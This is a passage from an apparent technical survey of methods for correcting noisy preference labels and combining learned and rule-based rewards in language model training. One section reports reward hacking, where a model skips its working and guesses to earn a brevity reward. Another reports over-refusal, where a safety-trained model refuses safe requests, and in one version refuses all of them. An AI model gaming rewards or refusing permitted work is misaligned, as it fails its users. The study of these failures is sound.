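The gains were smaller on harder questions. Lee and colleagues had seven models judge Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers to 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They kept only questions for which at least one of 50 answers was correct. Choosing an answer at random was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% for equal weighting, 51.2% for Weaver and 54.3% for FUSE. On 123 problems based on proposals for the International Mathematical Olympiad, FUSE and equal weighting tied at 63.8%, ahead of Weaver at 62.1%. The nine verifiers in that test were similarly accurate and nearly independent, so there was little reason to weight them differently.

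### Programs as voters

The verifiers in Weaver and FUSE are models with no explicit rules. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) returned to voters closer to declarative constraints in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*. Their system decides whether a room or poster design matches a description such as a music room with chairs and stands in a semicircle. The user labels about ten designs, and GPT-5.4 then writes 50 programs that test distances, directions and overlaps. Each program can accept a design, reject it or abstain.

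They made two changes to Weaver. First, they used a version of the accuracy estimate that allows abstentions, and dropped programs that abstained on more than 95% of designs. Second, they used a stricter filter, because Weaver failed with its original one. The new filter kept a program only if it did well on the ten labelled designs by at least one of three measures. One measure required at least 75% of the designs the program accepted to be good.

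Over 13 room tasks, the adapted Weaver reached an average F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a majority vote. Over 13 poster tasks, the figures were 0.79 and 0.62. Majority voting did badly where most programs were too strict and rejected good designs, because it gave those programs the same weight as the better ones. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the programs with four language models acting as judges, Weaver's estimated weights did no better than a majority vote in any of four comparisons.

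### A rater and a check as two voters

None of these experiments used human preference labels, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest that Weaver's estimates could improve the labels used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The calculations below apply the idea to a rater and a check and are not part of Weaver's experiments.

Let y be +1 if response A is better and −1 if B is better. The rater votes for the response they prefer. The check votes for A if only A passes, votes for B if only B passes, and abstains otherwise. If the developer assigns the names A and B at random after the voting, both true labels are equally common and each voter is equally accurate on both, as the three-voter formula requires.

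Suppose the rater and the check agree on 68% of the pairs on which both vote. Then a₁a₂ = 0.36, which is one equation with two unknowns. Each row of this table fits the data equally well:

| Rater's accuracy | Check's accuracy | Chance that the check is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 89% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 70% | 11% |

The developer should override the rater in the first case and keep the rater's label in the last case. Collecting more pairs would make the 68% figure more precise, but it would not show which row is right.

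Adding a third independent voter makes it possible to estimate the accuracy of all three. Suppose a second rater agrees with the first rater on 62% of pairs and with the check on 77%. The formula gives an accuracy of 70% for the first rater, 95% for the check and 80% for the second rater. These figures apply only to pairs on which the check votes. A rater who is often wrong about dates may be very good at judging tone, so the 70% is not a reason to give that rater's other labels less weight.

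### When voters share mistakes

A reward model used as a third voter may repeat the raters' mistakes if it was trained on their labels, although it can judge every pair at almost no cost. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed most factual errors in confident prose, and a reward model trained on such judgments could easily learn to favour confident prose too.

Suppose a rater and a reward model are each right on 70% of pairs. On 25% of pairs, both choose the same fluent but wrong response, and on another 10%, only one of them is wrong. They therefore agree 90% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would agree 58% of the time. The check is right on 95% of pairs, errs independently, and agrees with each of them 68% of the time. The formula gives:

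| Voter | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | 70% | 95% |
| Reward model | 70% | 95% |
| Check | 95% | 70% |

The formula has almost exactly reversed the accuracies. When the rater and the reward model choose A and the check chooses B, the estimated probability that A is better is 99%, but the true probability is 12%. A developer who trusted the estimate would keep nearly every mistake shared by the rater and the reward model and conclude that the check was unreliable.

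More data would not help, because the agreement rates are already exact. Adding more reward models trained on the same labels would make the problem worse, because they would agree with one another and outnumber the check. The problem also can't be detected with only three voters, because there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so some set of accuracies fits the data perfectly.

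The Weaver and FUSE papers don't show how often reward models repeat their raters' mistakes, because all the voters in them were models. But the models did share errors. Lee and colleagues found large correlations between the reward models in Weaver's data, even when they considered only correct answers or only wrong ones. Some of these correlations were positive and others negative, so they could have cancelled out in the average correlation of only about 0.03 that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported between verifiers' scores.

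### Remedies for correlated voters

One remedy is to specify which voters depend on each other. For example, Ratner and colleagues let users mark two labelling functions as similar, or mark one as usually correcting the other's mistakes. The model then estimates the strength of each link along with each voter's accuracy. In Sala and colleagues' method, every voter needs at least two others that are independent of it and of each other. Declaring a link between the rater and the reward model is not enough in the example above, because the check is then the only voter independent of the rater.

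A second check would solve this. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and uses a different source from the first check. It would agree with the first check on 86% of pairs and with the rater on 66%. Applying the formula to the rater and the two checks gives the correct 70% for the rater. If both checks relied on the same outdated table, however, their shared errors would make them agree more often, and the formula would overestimate their accuracy.

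Votes can show that some voters are linked, but not always which ones. With four independent voters, c₁₂ × c₃₄ must equal c₁₃ × c₂₄. If voters 1 and 2 are the rater and the reward model, and voters 3 and 4 are the two checks, the products are 0.58 and 0.12, so the voters cannot all be independent. But two checks that shared errors could produce the same mismatch. To tell which pair is linked, the developer has to know that the reward model learned from the raters' labels and that the checks have separate sources.

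FUSE's way of reducing dependence would not work on these preference votes. It relies on a measure of how three voters' votes vary together. When the names A and B are assigned at random, that measure averages zero whether or not the voters share mistakes, because swapping the names reverses every vote and the positive and negative terms cancel. FUSE would need votes that mark each response separately as correct or incorrect.

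Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent shared errors by having GPT-5.4 write a different plan for each program before writing the code. They found that the programs still overlapped in what they tested. Since one model wrote all of them from the same ten examples, a misunderstanding of the task could affect many programs.

The most dependable remedy is a sample of trusted labels, because measuring accuracy directly does not require independence. In the reward model example, estimates from 100 expert-labelled pairs would usually fall within about 9 percentage points of the rater's true accuracy of 70%, and within about 4 points of the check's 95%. That is precise enough to show that the formula had ranked them in the wrong order.

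## Adding rule scores to a learned reward

The methods so far use rules or agreement rates to work out which labels or judges to trust. Developers can instead train a reward model on the uncorrected preference labels and add a second score that depends on whether a response satisfies a rule. They then train the language model on the sum. They don't need to identify the wrong labels or estimate any rater's accuracy, but the rule score has to be large enough to outweigh the errors that the reward model has learned.

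### A constraint as a reward

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, showed that this kind of training is closely related to posterior regularization (PR). They wrote the PR projection as a search for the distribution q that minimizes

KL(q ‖ p) − α E_q[f(x)].

Here p is the current model, f(x) is higher when the output x satisfies the constraint better, and α is the constraint's weight. As in the tagging experiments, the solution has the form

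q*(x) = p(x) exp(αf(x)) / Z,

because the expression to minimize equals KL(q ‖ q*) − log Z, which is smallest when q equals q*.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref). Dividing by −τ turns this into the same problem, with π_ref in place of p and r(x)/τ in place of αf(x). The solution is therefore

π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/τ) / Z.

A constraint thus acts as a term in the reward. Suppose the total reward is the reward model's score plus w × f, where f is 1 if a response passes a check and 0 if it fails. The check then multiplies the odds of a passing response relative to a failing one by e^(w/τ), in addition to the reward model's effect.

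The match is exact when the designer supplies α, as Hu, Yang and colleagues assumed. In the version of PR that Ganchev and colleagues described, the designer instead states a bound, and the algorithm solves for the weight that meets it. In reinforcement learning, developers usually choose the weight by hand. The table shows the difference for questions about dates, with τ = 0.5. Its first column gives the share of correct dates after training on the reward model's score alone.

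| Correct without the check | Correct with a fixed weight of 1 | Weight needed for 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 1.79 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 99% | 0 |

With a fixed weight of 1, the model falls short of 90% on the hardest questions. That weight is higher than necessary on the easiest ones, where the model already meets the bound.

The two methods' distributions also cover different things. In the earlier labelling tasks, PR's distribution covered the possible hidden labels, so a rule could change the estimate of which label was right and, in Logic-LNCL, how much to trust each worker. In reinforcement learning, the distribution covers the responses the language model might write. An added reward can steer the language model away from a wrong date, but the wrong label stays in the reward model's training data and still affects how it scores other responses.

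### Rules for refusing unsafe requests

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI added rule-based rewards to a learned reward to teach models when and how to refuse a request. Human labels had caused problems. For example, some annotators ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

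OpenAI's researchers first wrote a policy that assigned each request one of three kinds of response. Requests for criminal advice, for example, should get a brief refusal, and users who express a wish to harm themselves should get a gentler, more supportive refusal. The model should answer everything else, including harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

They then broke the policy down into propositions, which are simple statements about a response that can be true or false. One is that the response contains a short apology, and another is that it criticizes the user. The system scores a response as follows:

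1. A language model called the grader reads the conversation and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature of the response.
2. Rules group the propositions into five classes, ranging from ideal to disallowed. An ideal brief refusal contains an apology and a statement that the model cannot help, without judgmental language or extra content. The probability of each class is the product of the probabilities of its propositions, rescaled so that the five classes add up to 1.
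3. A weighted sum of these features, roughly 20 for each kind of response, gives the rule score. The total reward is this score plus the reward model's score.

The system relies on the grader to check responses, but the grader can be wrong. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to refine its instructions. On these responses, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly on average, compared with 74.8% for the next size down. The largest grader was least accurate, at 82.9%, when judging whether a response complied fully with the request. DeepMind's earlier system Sparrow also used rules, but it relied on more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people.

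### Fitting the weights to a ranking

Mu and colleagues did not choose the weights by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they had a model write four responses of known quality. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with disallowed content. They then looked for weights that put the total rewards in the right order. The loss for a better response a and a worse response b is

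max(0, 1 + total(b) − total(a)),

which is zero only if a leads by at least 1.

In this invented example, the reward model was trained only on helpfulness and gives the highest reward to the response with criminal instructions. The worst response gets a rule score of 0, and the others get the smallest rule scores that bring the loss to zero.

| Response | Reward model | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
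| Brief, polite refusal | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Criminal instructions | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

If the reward model had scored the instructions at 5.0, the rule scores for both refusals would have to be 3 points higher. The weights therefore depend on how strongly the reward model errs. Fitting the weights is closer to PR than setting them by hand, because the designer states the result the rules should produce and an algorithm finds the weights. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

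The same weights have to work for many prompts, so individual responses can still end up in the wrong order. On held-out prompts, a flawed response outranked the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons when the model should refuse briefly and 1.5% when it should answer. With the smallest grader, these rates rose to 5.2% and 32.7%.

Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set scores, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one. With these scores, the model refused in the ideal style only 2.9% of the time. Multiplying the scores by ten raised this to 67.5%, while the fitted weights reached 76.7%. The hand-set scores also generally made the model refuse safe requests more often.

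### Results against human feedback

The main experiment compared three models trained on the same human labels for helpfulness. The first had no further safety training. The second also learned from human ratings of responses to the safety prompts, given by annotators who had worked under similar instructions for months. The third used the rule score instead of those ratings. Researchers on the team then judged the models' responses without knowing which model had written them.

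| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule score | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the first two columns. The human safety ratings gave the model a lower F1 than no safety training at all, because it refused so many safe requests. The rule score's F1 is only 1.3 points higher than that of the helpfulness labels, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The difference is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, where automated grading found 96.0% of responses safe with the rule score and 69.3% with helpfulness labels alone. The human ratings produced the safest model, at 99.8%.

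The human-ratings model in the table was the team's second attempt, after the first refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the ratings data included a badly rated refusal, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. This could happen even if every rating was correct. The researchers fixed it by adding about 50 different refusals to the data as examples of bad responses to safe prompts. The rule score avoids such gaps because the grader judges every response that the model tries during training.

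Rule scores also helped when the reward model was flawed. Adding them to the over-cautious reward model trained on human safety ratings reduced refusals of safe requests by about 16 percentage points. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, refusals fell by about 10 points and safety improved. These two tests come closest to correcting flawed human labels, because the reward models had already learned from the labels and the researchers left the models unchanged.

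The reward model was still useful. When Mu and colleagues used only the rule score on the safety prompts, the trained model refused slightly more safe requests. A list of propositions captures little of what makes an answer good, and the researchers expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has applied the method to its models. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI said the method had been part of its safety systems since GPT-4 launched.

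### Fact checks and generated code

OpenAI's rules describe a company policy. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead adds scores for factual correctness and for following explicit instructions, where raters and checks are more likely to disagree about what is correct. Its system, RewardAgent, adds the results of up to two checks to the score from ArmoRM, an existing reward model.

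A router, which is a language model given a short description of each check, selects which checks to run based on the user's request. A request for a 100-word poem needs a length check but probably no fact check.

The fact checker finds a point on which two responses contradict each other, writes a search query about it, gathers evidence, and scores both responses against the evidence. The evidence can come from a web search or from the language model itself. Checking only the contradictions takes far fewer searches than checking every claim. In the Titanic example, the checker would look up the year and ignore everything the two answers agree on, so it would miss any error they share.

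The instruction checker lists the request's requirements that a program can test, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. For each one, a language model writes a short Python program that returns 1 if the response meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. If the program fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again. The score is the average of the programs' results.

The total reward is

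r(x, y) = λ × preference score + Σᵢ wᵢ × score of check i,

where the sum covers the checks that the router selected. Peng and colleagues set λ and every wᵢ to 1.0. They suggest that a later version could adjust the weights to the request.

### When the sum overrides the preference score

Adding the scores with equal weights does not guarantee that a check overrides the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores Titanic answer A, which gives the wrong year, 1.5 points higher than answer B. If the fact checker gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, A still wins by 0.5.

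The check's effect depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning with τ = 0.5, the reward model alone would multiply the odds of A relative to B by e³, or about 20. With the check, the factor falls to e¹, or about 2.7, so training still favours the wrong answer, but less strongly.

When developers use the total to build preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), they keep only which response scored higher, and the standard loss ignores the size of the lead. If the reward model scores A 1.5 higher than B, A remains the preferred response and the check has no effect. If the lead is only 0.9, B becomes the preferred response and the check overrides the reward model.

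The check's weight must exceed 1.5 to reverse a lead of 1.5. If the reward model's scores gave the true odds that A is better, and its errors were independent of the check's, the right weight for a check that is correct with probability r would again be ln(r / (1 − r)). A check that is right 73% of the time would get a weight of 1, and one that is right 95% of the time would get a weight of 2.9, which would put B ahead by 1.4.

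Other reward models use other scales. With a weight of 1, the check would almost always override the reward model if typical leads were 0.1 points, and almost never change the result if they were 10 points. Peng and colleagues do not report how far apart ArmoRM's scores usually are. The fact checker's scale is also unclear, because they describe scores from 0 to 1 but their published prompt specifies scores from 1 to 10.

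### What the checks added

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on benchmarks where the task is to pick the better of two responses. RM-Bench's hard setting pairs a correct response with an incorrect one in a more attractive style, much like the Titanic example. JudgeBench tests knowledge. To test instruction following, they built IFBench, a 444-item benchmark unrelated to the later one of the same name. They used GPT-4o to add three to five requirements to each instruction, and each item pairs a response that meets all of them with one that breaks at least one. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly when GPT-4o mini runs the checks.

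| Benchmark | ArmoRM alone | With checks | With checks and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, normal | 76.7 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 34.6 | 60.2 | 59.7 |
| JudgeBench | 51.9 | 68.2 | 60.7 |
| IFBench | 62.9 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| Overall | 56.5 | 72.5 | 70.3 |

ArmoRM chose correctly on 34.6% of the hard pairs, where random choice would get 50%, so it usually scored the stylish wrong response higher. The checks reversed enough of these choices to raise accuracy to 60.2%, but the system still got about two in five pairs wrong. GPT-4o mini got 15.0% when it judged the hard pairs directly, and became useful only when it had a specific contradiction to resolve.

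Web search lowered the overall score from 72.5% to 70.3%, mostly because of a lower score on JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading text. Checking facts against outside sources is therefore not necessarily more reliable than relying on a model's memory.

They also replaced each check with a single prompt asking the same language model to score the response. Without the fact-checking steps, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench overall and from 68.2% to 52.9% on JudgeBench. Without the generated programs, accuracy on IFBench fell from 75.5% to 60.4%. Most of the improvement came from how the checks worked, since an extra score from the same model added little.

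The router also made mistakes that lowered scores. When the researchers chose the appropriate check for each benchmark, the GPT-4o mini version improved by about two to four points on each. A cheaper version built on Llama 3 8B rose from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench, so much of its weakness there came from running the wrong check or none.

To test whether better rewards led to better models, Peng and colleagues used the Llama version to choose preference pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. One set of pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from various models. For the other, the model being trained generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts. In both sets, the highest-scoring response was used as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

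| Source of pairs and reward | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardAgent | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Model's own responses, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Model's own responses, RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 |

TriviaQA and TruthfulQA test factual answers, and IFEval and CELLO test whether a model follows instructions. On UltraFeedback, the checks raised scores on two of the four tests and slightly lowered them on the other two. With the model's own responses, they raised scores on all four, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. The TriviaQA results suggest that the checks mainly kept training from making the model worse. Training on ArmoRM's choices lowered the score by about two to three points, while training on RewardAgent's left it slightly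 above the starting point.

### Rules extracted from the preference labels

Mu and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, and RewardAgent takes its requirements from each user's request. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) extracted rules from the preference labels themselves. They showed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 two responses, told it which one was preferred, and asked it to explain why. R1 then turned each explanation into general rules and merged the duplicates. 256 UltraFeedback examples yielded 25 rules, such as "Address all components of the user's query comprehensively without omission or tangential content."

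During training, a smaller model checks whether each response satisfies each rule. The rule score is the share of rules satisfied, multiplied by 10 and reduced by 7.5 to bring it into the same range as the reward model's scores. Subtracting 7.5 doesn't affect which responses training favours, because the algorithm compares each response with the average for the same prompt. Multiplying by 10 does, because it makes each of the 25 rules worth 0.4 points. A response therefore has to satisfy four more rules than another to outscore one that the reward model rates 1.5 points higher.

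On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and adjusts for response length, AutoRule won 21.6% of comparisons, against 16.8% for the best baseline with the same reward model. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts the gain was only about one point. AutoRule also held up better during a second pass through the training data, after two of the three baselines had started to decline.

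It is less clear that the extracted rules caused the gain. Wang and Xiong told the smaller model to accept a response only if it satisfied the rule and was concise. In two variants that dropped the conciseness condition, the rescaling or both, the AlpacaEval result fell to 16.5% and 14.5%, no better than the best baseline. The conciseness condition, which the researchers added themselves, may therefore explain a good part of the improvement.

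Rules extracted this way can also inherit label errors. If the raters chose the Titanic answer with the wrong year, R1 has to justify that choice, and it might produce a rule that responses should give plenty of detail and context. The rule score and the reward model would then both overrate the same confident paragraph.

Combining many examples offers some protection, because a single wrong label is unlikely to shape a rule that also has to fit other examples. One of the rules from a second dataset also puts factual accuracy first. But a preference that most raters share, such as a taste for long answers, would easily end up in the rules. Wang and Xiong found that each UltraFeedback rule agreed with the labels on 67% to 86% of the pairs it could distinguish. As with CoDL's accuracy figures, this measure lowers a rule's score when it corrects a wrong label. The UltraFeedback labels also came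 from an AI rater, so this part of the experiment did not test errors by people.

Hu, Yang and colleagues had already found that a learned constraint depends on the examples used to train it. They trained a model to fill gaps in sentences and a constraint to score how well the added words fitted. Training the constraint to tell real sentences from the model's own reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 30.3 to 28.7, but training it on the model's output alone raised perplexity to 31.3. For preference rules, the equivalent of real sentences would be a set of labels that experts had reviewed.

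### When one reward is easier to earn

Many developers now add several rewards together. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the language model Kimi k1.5 was trained on verifiable rewards, a learned reward model and a separately weighted length reward. The paper notes that developers who combine rewards this way share the problem of keeping any one component from dominating.

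In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that adding rewards together can fail even when each reward is reasonable. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short response. One model learned to skip the working and guess. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, it answered only 1, but the correct answer is 4.

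Suppose a worked solution is right 60% of the time and earns 1 point when it is, while a quick guess is always wrong but always earns 1 point for being short. The solution earns 0.6 points on average, less than the guess. Reducing the reward for brevity to 0.5 makes the solution score higher, but the guess still scores higher on a problem the model solves only 30% of the time. Li and colleagues found that a lower weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and that a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. *GDPO* (2026) reports that models often maximize the easier of two rewards at the expense of the harder one, even when the two are weighted equally.

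In preference training, fluent prose may be easier to produce than correct facts, so a model could get most of its total score from the learned reward while failing the fact check. If the rule checks format or length instead, the model could get most of its score from the rule, because an almost empty response might pass.

Li and colleagues address this by giving the easier reward only when the response also earns the more important one. Trained this way, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the rewards were simply added. Its responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise found that using a correctness check as a gate worked better than adding its score at every step of a solution. Applied to preferences, a gate would give a response no credit for style unless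 it passed the check.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a less strict alternative. It subtracts a reference response's score from each score and takes log σ of the difference before adding the results. Suppose response A is 5 points above the reference on preference and 2 below it on accuracy, while response B is 1 above it on both. Without the transformation, the differences add up to 3 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks higher. With it, the totals are −2.13 for A and −0.63 for B, so B ranks higher. A transformed score cannot exceed zero, which limits how much a very high preference score can offset a poor accuracy score.

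In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) confined the reward model's scores to separate ranges for responses that fail and pass the check. Failing responses score between −a and a, and passing responses score between 1 − b and 1 + b. When a and b are both 0.1, failing responses score at most 0.1 and passing responses at least 0.9, so every passing response outscores every failing one. The reward model only affects the ranking of responses with the same check result. On mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify, this method scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% for the check alone and 54.6% for the reward model alone.

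Such a strict priority makes the check's own errors more harmful. Tao and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on 750 responses to problems of this kind. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they recognized only 10% to 68% of the correct ones, often missing answers in an unexpected format. When a checker rejects a correct answer, the method ranks that answer below every response that passes, whatever score the reward model gives it.

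## Relabelling preference pairs with web search, code and second opinions

Adding a rule score to a learned reward leaves incorrect preference labels in the data. Developers can instead correct the labels before training a reward model or running DPO. They need evidence about which response is better, either from an outside source, such as a web search or a test run of the code, or from another person or model that judges the same pair. They also have to decide whether to keep, drop or reverse a label that the evidence contradicts.

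### An AI rater with tools

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), from the University of Cambridge and Apple, gave AI raters tools for checking responses. Their system judges a pair as follows:

1. A language model answers set questions about each response, such as whether it contains arithmetic that needs careful checking. The answers determine which tools run.
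2. If no tool applies, an ordinary AI rater judges the pair. If a tool applies to only one of the responses, the system picks at random between the ordinary rater and the tools.
3. The fact checker splits a response into single claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web up to three times per claim. A language model decides whether the results support the claim.
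4. The code checker runs the code in OpenAI's code interpreter, which can also write its own tests. The arithmetic checker uses the same interpreter with instructions to verify calculations.
5. A language model reads both responses and all the tools' findings, then picks the better response.

RewardAgent gives each check a fixed weight, whereas in this system the language model in the last step sets how much a false claim counts, and that weight may differ from pair to pair.

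Findeis and colleagues tested the system on pairs for which they knew the better response. For long factual answers, they had GPT-4o mini answer each of 100 prompts twice, then put one to three false names, numbers or dates into one of the two responses. For programming, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failing solutions by GPT-4. They also used RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows how often the AI raters picked the better response.

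| Task | AI rater | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, short prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

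On factual answers, a more detailed prompt improved GPT-4o almost as much as the tools did, and adding the tools to that prompt gained only two more points. The tools helped most in programming, where the raters without them did worse than chance. GPT-4 wrote all the wrong solutions, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI raters favoured writing that resembled their own. Running the code counteracted this bias, but the gain might be smaller if the same model had written both responses.

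In other tests, the tools did not help or made results worse. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, the system with tools was right only about 56% of the time, less often than the detailed prompt without tools. On easy programming tasks, where the GPT-4-class raters were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points, possibly because running the code introduced errors of its own.

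On general chat and safety pairs, the system fell back on the ordinary rater 74% of the time and lost less than two points. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of its mistakes on these pairs and found that nine involved the wrong tool. In some cases, the system fact-checked responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one when it should have chosen the refusal.

### Would the tools correct human raters?

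This system corrects AI raters, and the researchers did not use it to change human labels. They did ask three people to label the long factual pairs. Leaving out ties, they picked the better response 76.8% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the best result with tools. They also called 18% of the pairs ties, although one response in every pair contained planted errors.

A four-point lead in accuracy is a weak basis for overriding people. If a person is right 76.8% of the time, the system is right 81% of the time, and their errors are independent, the system is right in only 56% of their disagreements. If three such people also made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 86% of the time.

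For the method to work on human labels, the tools would have to be clearly more accurate than the raters on the pairs where the two disagree. They would also have to find naturally occurring errors as easily as planted ones. The labelling instructions would have to put correctness first, which mattered less for the test pairs because the researchers had kept the two responses similar in style. Pairs that no tool can check should keep their original human label, because replacing it with an AI rater's choice would change labels without any outside evidence.

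### People with search engines and AI assistants

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI gave the tools to people instead. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets to train reward models. More than 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models.

The team began with a small set of preference pairs that people could verify. Language models first wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, and what a good response should contain. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the authors, then chose the better response. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes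 and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team would have produced roughly 100,000 labels at a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months.

One experiment tested how much the tools contributed. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs, each under a different condition, and the researchers added each set to the training data of the same initial reward model. The table shows the resulting models' average benchmark scores.

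| What the annotators could use | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| Initial model, no new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also the notes | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The tools account for 2.1 points of the 3.2-point gain. Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by at most 0.6 points, so differences between the sets probably do not explain the result. This is more direct evidence that outside checks improve human labels than the Cambridge and Apple study provides. However, the experiment measured label quality only through the reward models trained on the labels.

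### From verified labels to millions of pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used the verified labels to guide automatic labelling. They repeated these steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, and test it on the human-verified pairs.
2. For each verified pair, look for similar unverified pairs. If the reward model gets the verified pair wrong, take eight similar pairs. If it gives the right answer a probability p, take 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A pair answered correctly with 90% confidence therefore brings in only one new pair.
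3. Have several language models label the new pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples, and combine their answers.

This process covered fewer than a million pairs. Automatic filters handled the remaining tens of millions. If the best reward model so far gave the recorded label a probability above 50%, the pair needed no new label. Otherwise, language models judged it again, with verified pairs as examples. The researchers also trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified labels alone. They kept a recorded label only if the gold model agreed with it and either the best reward model or the language models did too.

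The researchers kept 26 million pairs in the curated set and discarded 14 million. In an experimental version, they reversed labels in the discarded pool and trained on those pairs as well. This raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

A separate comparison shows how much the reversals depended on the human-verified labels. The researchers repeated the eight rounds using only the best reward model and language models that saw no human-verified examples. These are the scores after the last round:

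| Treatment of contradicted labels | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Drop | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Drop some and reverse others | 83.0 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, adding the reversed labels raised the score by two to five points at every stage. Without that guidance, adding them lowered the score in seven of the nine measurements.

People who checked a sample of the filters' decisions agreed with 86% of the labels the filters kept and 92% of those they reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, agreement fell to 71% for kept labels and 60% for reversed ones. Despite this check, Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously verify the pool of reversed pairs.

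The large-scale reversals also provide little evidence about human errors. The researchers had put all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage, so the millions of labels they filtered later came from AI raters or other automatic methods.

Some of the measured gain on benchmarks may come from learning the benchmarks' own mistakes. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, four of which Liu, Zeng and colleagues had used. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for similar reward models. A more accurate model should agree with fewer wrong labels. Land and Bikel suggest that the training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that developers may have tuned the data or model too closely to them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues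 had removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter search found no further contamination.

### When the evidence is another model's opinion

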